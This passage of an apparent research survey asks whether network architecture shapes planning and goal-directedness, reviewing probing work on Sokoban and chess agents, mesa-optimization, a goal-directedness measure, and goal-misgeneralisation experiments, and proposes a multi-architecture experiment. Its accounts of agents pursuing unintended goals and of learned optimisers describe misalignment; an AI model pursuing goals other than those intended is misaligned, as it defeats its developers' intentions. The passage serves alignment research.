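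The probe for the agent's own direction predicted its moves with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 72 out of 100, but changing the probe's answer changed the agent's action accordingly in only 7 per cent of cases. For box directions, the F1 score was 86 and the changes worked in 49 per cent of cases. Changes seemed less likely to work if they would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any harmless one worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent. The network thus appears to plan mainly in terms of boxes, and a probe's ability to predict the agent's path is poor evidence that the network uses that information.

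The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how the network constructs the plan. The plan can be read without a probe, because many channels of the memory each stand for one direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. The network first marks squares next to boxes and targets. Its convolutional filters then extend these marks along the channel's direction or around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters spread back along the route until it disappears and another can replace it. Where two routes leave the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed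 active.

Erasing what the 59 channels that hold routes had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The main mechanisms recurred in four networks trained from other seeds.

How the network evaluates routes is less clear. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them, and likened the strength of a channel to an estimate of value. But this strength doesn't reflect a route's length, even though every move reduces the reward. The network tends to choose the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. This preference depends on filters that extend a route only a few squares at a time. A network that could link distant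 squares in a single step would have to learn to prefer short routes in some other way.

### Look-ahead in a chess transformer

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the tree search that the engine combines it with. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The version they analysed receives only the current position, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same simplification for the same network. Because the network has no recurrence and runs without search, any look-ahead has to take place within one pass through the layers.

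Jenner and colleagues used puzzles in which the first player has a single winning move, the opponent replies, and the first player moves again. They kept 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each, they altered the board slightly so that the network preferred a different move. They then copied activity from the altered input into the network's processing of the original, as Wang and colleagues did with Mamba, but one square and layer at a time.

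The square where the third move ends was unusually important. Copying its activity in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the largest effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower the same probability to about 37 per cent.

One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Removing this link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

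This is good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that require look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker when the reply landed on a different square, so some of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. The experiments also follow one good line of play, and don't show that the network compares several lines, as it would normally need to do to evaluate a plan.

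The chess result can't be compared with the DRC result either. Leela's network learned to predict the choices of a tree search, so its training data already contained the results of looking ahead, whereas the DRC learned from reward alone.

### Learned optimisation in transformers

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, proposes a different kind of internal problem-solving, in which a transformer trained on next-token prediction can acquire a second learning algorithm. The transformer would learn in context by using gradient descent to fit a small model to the sequence as it reads.

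A single layer can do this in a simple case. Suppose the sequence contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the small model predicts y as wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new x is then

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

This is attention without its usual normalisation, with the xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and x as the query.

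One step of gradient descent is not always enough. With a step size of 0.2, one step gives the correct answer, w = 2, for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but gives w = 4, twice the correct answer, for (1, 2) and (3, 6). *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the data, training leads a one-layer linear transformer to carry out one step of gradient descent, but that the result recovers the true distribution only if the data meet a stronger condition.

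The term "mesa-optimization" comes from a 2019 paper that Skalse co-wrote, and refers to a learned model that itself optimises for something. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) object that fitting a regression in this way is not agentic behaviour. This seems right, because the transformer evaluates and reduces error on data it has already received, but does not compare future actions by their consequences. The regression research therefore shows that attention can support an optimisation procedure, but not that a transformer plans.

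### Unable to plan, slower to learn, or planning differently

A network's architecture might prevent it from planning, make it need more data to learn to plan, or lead it to plan by another method. The work on chess and regression doesn't compare architectures, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. The Sokoban experiments can, but only for recurrent and feed-forward convolutional networks.

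In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights and a ResNet with 3.07 million. They tuned the settings on both networks and used the same ones for each. The table gives the percentage of new levels solved by one run of each.

| Moves of training | DRC, ordinary levels | ResNet, ordinary levels | DRC, medium levels | ResNet, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
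| 100 million | 95.4 | 87.8 | 47.9 | 18.6 |
| 500 million | 97.9 | 93.1 | 66.6 | 39.7 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 95.4 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 97.9 | 76.6 | 59.4 |

The ResNet needed ten times as much training as the DRC to solve 95.4 per cent of ordinary levels, and four times as much to solve 97.9 per cent. On medium levels, it was still improving when training ended but remained far behind. The medium levels may have put the ResNet at a disadvantage, because Guez and colleagues chose levels that a small DRC failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory erased before every move, and the ResNet also has no memory between moves.

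The ResNet also seems to form plans. A probe predicted its future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5, close to the DRC's, although on easier levels. Taufeeque and colleagues did not report changing these plans, but Bush and colleagues changed the plans of their own 24-block ResNet. Changes at the first layer usually redirected both the agent and the boxes. Probes for box movements improved up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's movements up to about layer 16, as if the network first planned the pushes and then how to reach them. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that planning in Sokoban does not require recurrence.

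Waiting can improve the DRC's plan, which is stored between moves, but not the ResNet's, which is computed afresh before each move. The DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. These detours reduce its reward, but the F1 score of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during them, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. An observer could notice this difference between the architectures without looking at their weights.

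It is harder to show that an architecture cannot do something, because a failure may come from the trained weights. The trained DRC, with its output layers replaced so that it could handle larger boards, solved winding levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much time it had to compute. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending filters by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable. The network then solved a 40 by 40 level, so the architecture could support much longer plans than its trained weights did.

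## Whether architecture affects learning to pursue goals

An agent can plan well without having a goal of its own. A navigation program plans a route to whatever address the driver enters. An agent can also pursue a goal without planning, as an insect does when it keeps turning towards a stronger scent. Two agents that plan equally well can pursue different goals. Architecture could therefore affect whether an agent plans, whether it pursues a goal, or which goal it pursues, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

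Better planning can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a biased estimate of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the environment could make this agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Behaviour is more goal-directed the more an assumed goal helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a candidate goal, such as getting cheese. For every level of success an agent could have, they find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that reaches this level but is otherwise as random as possible. They then take the policy π that best predicts the agent's actual choices and compare it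 with random guessing:

MEG = max over π of the average of Σ [ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)].

Here d is the action the agent took, s is what it observed, n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives this move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

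A mouse that always goes left has an MEG of 0 for cheese, because no degree of cheese-seeking predicts its moves better than a coin toss. But if the cheese is always on the left, the same mouse has the maximum MEG of 0.69. MEG can therefore distinguish a habit from a goal only if the situations vary. It also depends on which goal is being tested, since the same mouse has an MEG of 0.69 for being on the left.

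The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a comparison of architectures has to use the same tasks for all of them. For ten moves with four options each, the maximum is 10 ln 4, or about 13.9.

### The conjecture as an argument

Skalse's conjecture about goal-directed behaviour depends on three premises:

1. Architectures favour different functions among those that fit the training data.
2. A goal-directed policy and a set of fixed rules can both fit the same training.
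3. The differences in what architectures favour affect which of these a network learns.

If all three are true, changing a network's architecture changes how likely it is to learn to pursue goals. The size of that change is still an empirical question.

There is good evidence that small networks of different architectures tend to learn different functions. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments, every LSTM without attention learned to count from one training example, but no transformer did.

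Training can also easily reward a habit as much as the pursuit of a goal. If an agent always starts at the same place in the same maze, it can earn the full reward by searching for the exit or by repeating a memorised series of moves. Training on a thousand different mazes rules out the memorised series, but it may not rule out a more general habit, such as following the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

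The third premise has the least direct evidence. Architecture could influence which goal an agent learns without changing the probability that it learns one. For example, agents with one architecture might recognise a target by its colour and agents with another by its shape, but both might pursue their targets equally persistently.

### Why architecture might favour learned optimisers

The theoretical case for the third premise comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Skalse co-wrote. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search. This definition is narrower than goal-directed behaviour because it concerns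 how a system works inside.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the details of an architecture to significantly affect whether training produces an optimiser. At one extreme, a table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimiser. At the other, a learner that looks for the shortest program might well find one, because a search procedure can be much shorter than the list of answers it produces. A route through a maze with 20 two-way forks takes 20 bits to write down, so the routes through 1,000 such mazes take 20,000 bits, but a single search program could solve them all.

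Real architectures lie between these extremes, and several of their properties could matter. A recurrent network can store intermediate results and continue a computation over many steps, which makes a long search easier. Limited size and shared weights favour compact policies, such as search procedures, but a limit on computing time favours rules of thumb. Training also has to reach a search procedure through small improvements, which is difficult if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

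Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of varied training with a simple model. An environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can contribute x bits of search of its own costs f(x), and training divides the rest of the budget among the N situations. Each situation then receives a total of

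(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and the network's own search contributes 2 per cent of the total. With ten situations, the best x is 5, and its search contributes 40 per cent. With 20 situations, its search contributes the whole total.

Architecture could enter this model through f. If search takes four times the resources in another architecture, the best x for ten situations falls from 5 to 1.25, and the share falls from 40 to 12 per cent. But with 40 situations the best x is 5 again, so more varied training can make up for a less suitable architecture.

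Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They chose theory over experiments partly because no general, precise definition of an optimiser exists. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

The argument from simplicity also depends on what is simple for a given architecture. A short program can be hard for a network to learn. For example, the ReLU network failed to learn the remainder of a sum. The listed properties also don't clearly favour one of the main architectures. An LSTM carries a state from step to step, but a transformer can use the text it has written as a memory. In Sokoban, a ResNet without memory between moves also seemed to form plans, and networks designed to resemble planning algorithms did worse than a plain CNN.

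### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

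"Move right" is close to a fixed rule, so this result is weak evidence of a learned goal. A second experiment is more convincing. Agents learned to find cheese in varied mazes, where it was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they still went to the corner. Reaching a corner in an unfamiliar maze takes detours, which a fixed series of moves would not produce.

To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared how well an agent's path in a small grid was explained by an attempt to reach some square and by a policy without any goal. When a simulated path led reliably to the goal's old position, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was over 99.9 per cent. When the path came from a memorised route that failed from a new starting point, the probability was about 7 per cent.

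Langosco and colleagues argue that whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. But all the agents they trained were feed-forward networks, and they report no comparison of architectures. The closest they come is showing that two parts of one CoinRun agent learned different substitutes for the coin it was rewarded for reaching. When they made the wall at the end of a level passable, the policy, which chooses actions, took the agent through it all 114 times it got that far, but the critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the position just before the wall.

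An agent may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) analyses one of these maze agents, which has 15 convolutional layers. The agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, and its network represented these goals in several places.

### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's goals depend on its training history. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents were trained to reach a single goal object, such as a red cross, and others learned a second one afterwards. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

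The agents' choices were fairly coherent, although nothing in the training required this. In an analysis of 108 agents, Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted the choice between two objects from the difference between the two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the agents had something like preferences and did not behave erratically with unfamiliar objects.

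Earlier goals also persisted. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the feature values until the current goal object reaches a target value. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts at 2 because it is red. Training adds the missing 2 by raising red to 3 and ring to 1. The red cross is now worth 5 and the red ring 4, so the agent prefers its old goal to its new one.

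In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. A table of numbers called the saliency matrix describes these effects. With the same matrix for all 298 agents, the model predicted their choices well, even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two.

The saliency matrix would probably differ between architectures, but Brown and Young used only one, a CNN, with a single seed for each agent. They found that shape influenced the agents more than colour did, and attributed this to the inductive bias of CNNs. But Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, and when those agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Those agents were also CNNs, so convolution alone can't explain a preference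 for shape. The two studies used different network designs, pictures and mazes, and any of these might explain the different results.

### A language model in a grid world

Language model agents usually receive their goal in the prompt, so they raise a different question. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a transformer from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid described in text. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time in 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time in 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

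Some of the mistakes may come from wrong beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. They also found information about several future moves in the model's activity. But changing the activity in a single layer at the positions they had probed did not change the model's actions, so it is unclear how the model uses this information.

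The model also tended to move towards objects that look like goals. In grids with no door, it still picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would be an effect of the training data. They tested only one model and leave other architectures to future work, so the study shows that a transformer can pursue an assigned goal, but not whether another architecture would do so more or less readily.

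### The nearest comparisons of architectures

No known experiment trains several architectures on the same ambiguous task and compares how often they learn a goal, or which goal they learn. A small study may exist, but the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation don't include this comparison.

Some related studies vary the architecture. *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested how agents follow new instructions about which objects to collect or avoid. An agent that follows instructions should do better than a random one when the instructions are reliable and worse when they are deceptive. Only one design did both in every setting. A version of it also generalised well with random, untrained convolutional layers, which is strong evidence that the architecture mattered. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in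 Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), agents with a modular policy succeeded at 76 per cent of new goals, compared with 15 per cent for agents whose policy processed the whole scene at once. In both studies the goal came from an instruction, so they measure how well agents carry out goals they receive, not which goal an agent adopts when its training leaves the choice open.

Architecture made little difference in another test. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) trained agents to reach a position that changed occasionally and was visible only briefly. When the agents received a full history of observations, LSTMs, transformers and simple feed-forward networks all quickly fell to a success rate of zero. The paper suggests that the form of the input may have mattered more than the architecture. This test also measured ability, so it doesn't show what a successful agent would have pursued.

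*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that adding a component that rejects unsuitable targets reduces goal misgeneralisation. This is a reason to expect some designs to matter, but comparing LSTMs with transformers, rather than adding a component, could give a different result.

### Data, reward and chance

The main alternative to Skalse's conjecture is that an agent's goals depend far more on its data, its rewards and the length of its training than on its architecture. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation give a lot of evidence that training matters. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. In the maze, the agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared in a fairly large region around it.

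Longer episodes can have a similar effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents earned reward by collecting apples and lost it when monsters hit them. Shields gave protection from monsters but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not, because they had encountered situations without monsters during training. The improvement came from more varied experience, so it doesn't show what longer training on the same situations would do. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of easily learned features, but did not test this.

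Agents with the same architecture can also learn different goals by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents of one architecture in a simpler version of the maze with the yellow line. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although only the random seed differed. The network receives colour as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow consists of red and green. An agent that detects the yellow line by its green value will also respond to a green line, while one that uses the red value will prefer the yellow gem. An apparent preference for shape can therefore result from which colour value the agent happened to learn to use.

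All these effects occurred within one architecture, so although they show that data and chance can have a large influence, they do not show that architecture matters little. The two explanations are also compatible, because inductive bias matters most when several goals fit the training data, and moving a few coins rules some of those goals out. One architecture might need 1 per cent of the coins in unusual places to learn to pursue the coin, and another might need 5 per cent. Architecture would then have an effect that developers could remove by changing the data.

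Because agents with the same architecture differ between seeds, comparing architectures requires many seeds. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents with one architecture pursue a certain goal, compared with 40 per cent with another. With ten seeds per architecture, the standard error of that 20-point difference is about 22 points. With 100 seeds each, it is about 7 points. Rare behaviour requires even more seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent in 512 with a strong and unusual preference, and a sample of 100 seeds would miss behaviour that rare about four times in five.

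### Why deployed agents cannot settle the matter

Suppose a commercial agent based on a transformer pursues its tasks more persistently than one based on a state-space model. The architecture might be the cause, but the two products would almost certainly also differ in size, training text, rewards, instructions and tools. Brown and Young point out that developers usually train leading models in several stages, some of them meant to shape the model's values. Their maze agents kept preferences from the first of only two stages, so two models with the same final stage could still have different goals.

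Each product also usually comes from a single training run, so there is no baseline of runs that differ only in their seeds. A more capable agent can look more goal-directed because it fails less often. Comparing more products would not remove these problems if developers who choose the same architecture also tend to train in similar ways.

### An experiment that could

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train a CNN, an LSTM, a transformer and a state-space model with the same observations, rewards and reinforcement learning algorithm, and tune each with equal effort. Each architecture would need at least 100 random seeds. The researchers would compare agents that solve ordinary new mazes equally well, and also agents that have had equal amounts of training, because an agent that learns slowly may need more training to reach the same skill.

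The training mazes would be set up so that an agent could succeed by learning any of several things. For instance, the maze could always be the same, with the agent starting at the bottom left and the cheese at the top right. The table shows how agents that had learned different things would behave in three tests.

| What the agent learned | Start moved | Usual route blocked, detour open | Cheese moved |
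|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised series of moves | gets lost | gets stuck | goes to the corner |
| "Go up or right whenever possible" | often reaches the corner | gets stuck if the detour leads down or left | goes to the corner |
| The goal of reaching the corner | reaches the corner | takes the detour | goes to the corner |
| The goal of reaching the cheese | reaches the cheese | takes the detour | goes to the cheese |

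Moving the cheese shows which goal an agent has, but it can't distinguish an agent with the goal of reaching the corner from one that heads there out of habit. Blocking the route distinguishes them better, especially if the detour first leads away from the corner. Skalse's conjecture is about the share of seeds whose agents take such detours, while most experiments on goal misgeneralisation have measured which goal an agent pursues.

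The tests also have to rule out incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such a check in a game where agents collect keys to open chests. At most three chests are within reach in the test levels, so an agent that carries more than three keys probably overvalues them. An agent that can't navigate would not collect so many. In the maze, the researchers could calculate MEG for the corner and the cheese, using the same set of altered mazes for every agent. They could also fit a separate saliency matrix to each architecture and check whether the matrices differ more between architectures than between two groups of seeds from one architecture.

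To compare the influence of architecture with that of training, the researchers would repeat the experiment, varying the length of training and the share of mazes in which the start, the route or the cheese had moved. If the agents were equally capable but the share that were goal-directed differed between architectures by much more than chance would produce, the third premise would be true for these tasks. The researchers could then compare the size of that difference directly with the effect of, say, moving the cheese in 2 per cent of the mazes. Changing one component at a time would show whether the difference came from recurrence, attention or something less obvious, such as how a transformer encodes positions.

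Results from mazes might not carry over to language models, which learn from text full of descriptions of people pursuing goals. To run a similar experiment on language models, researchers could train several architectures from scratch on the same text, give them the same reinforcement learning, and then test them with prompts that do not specify a goal.
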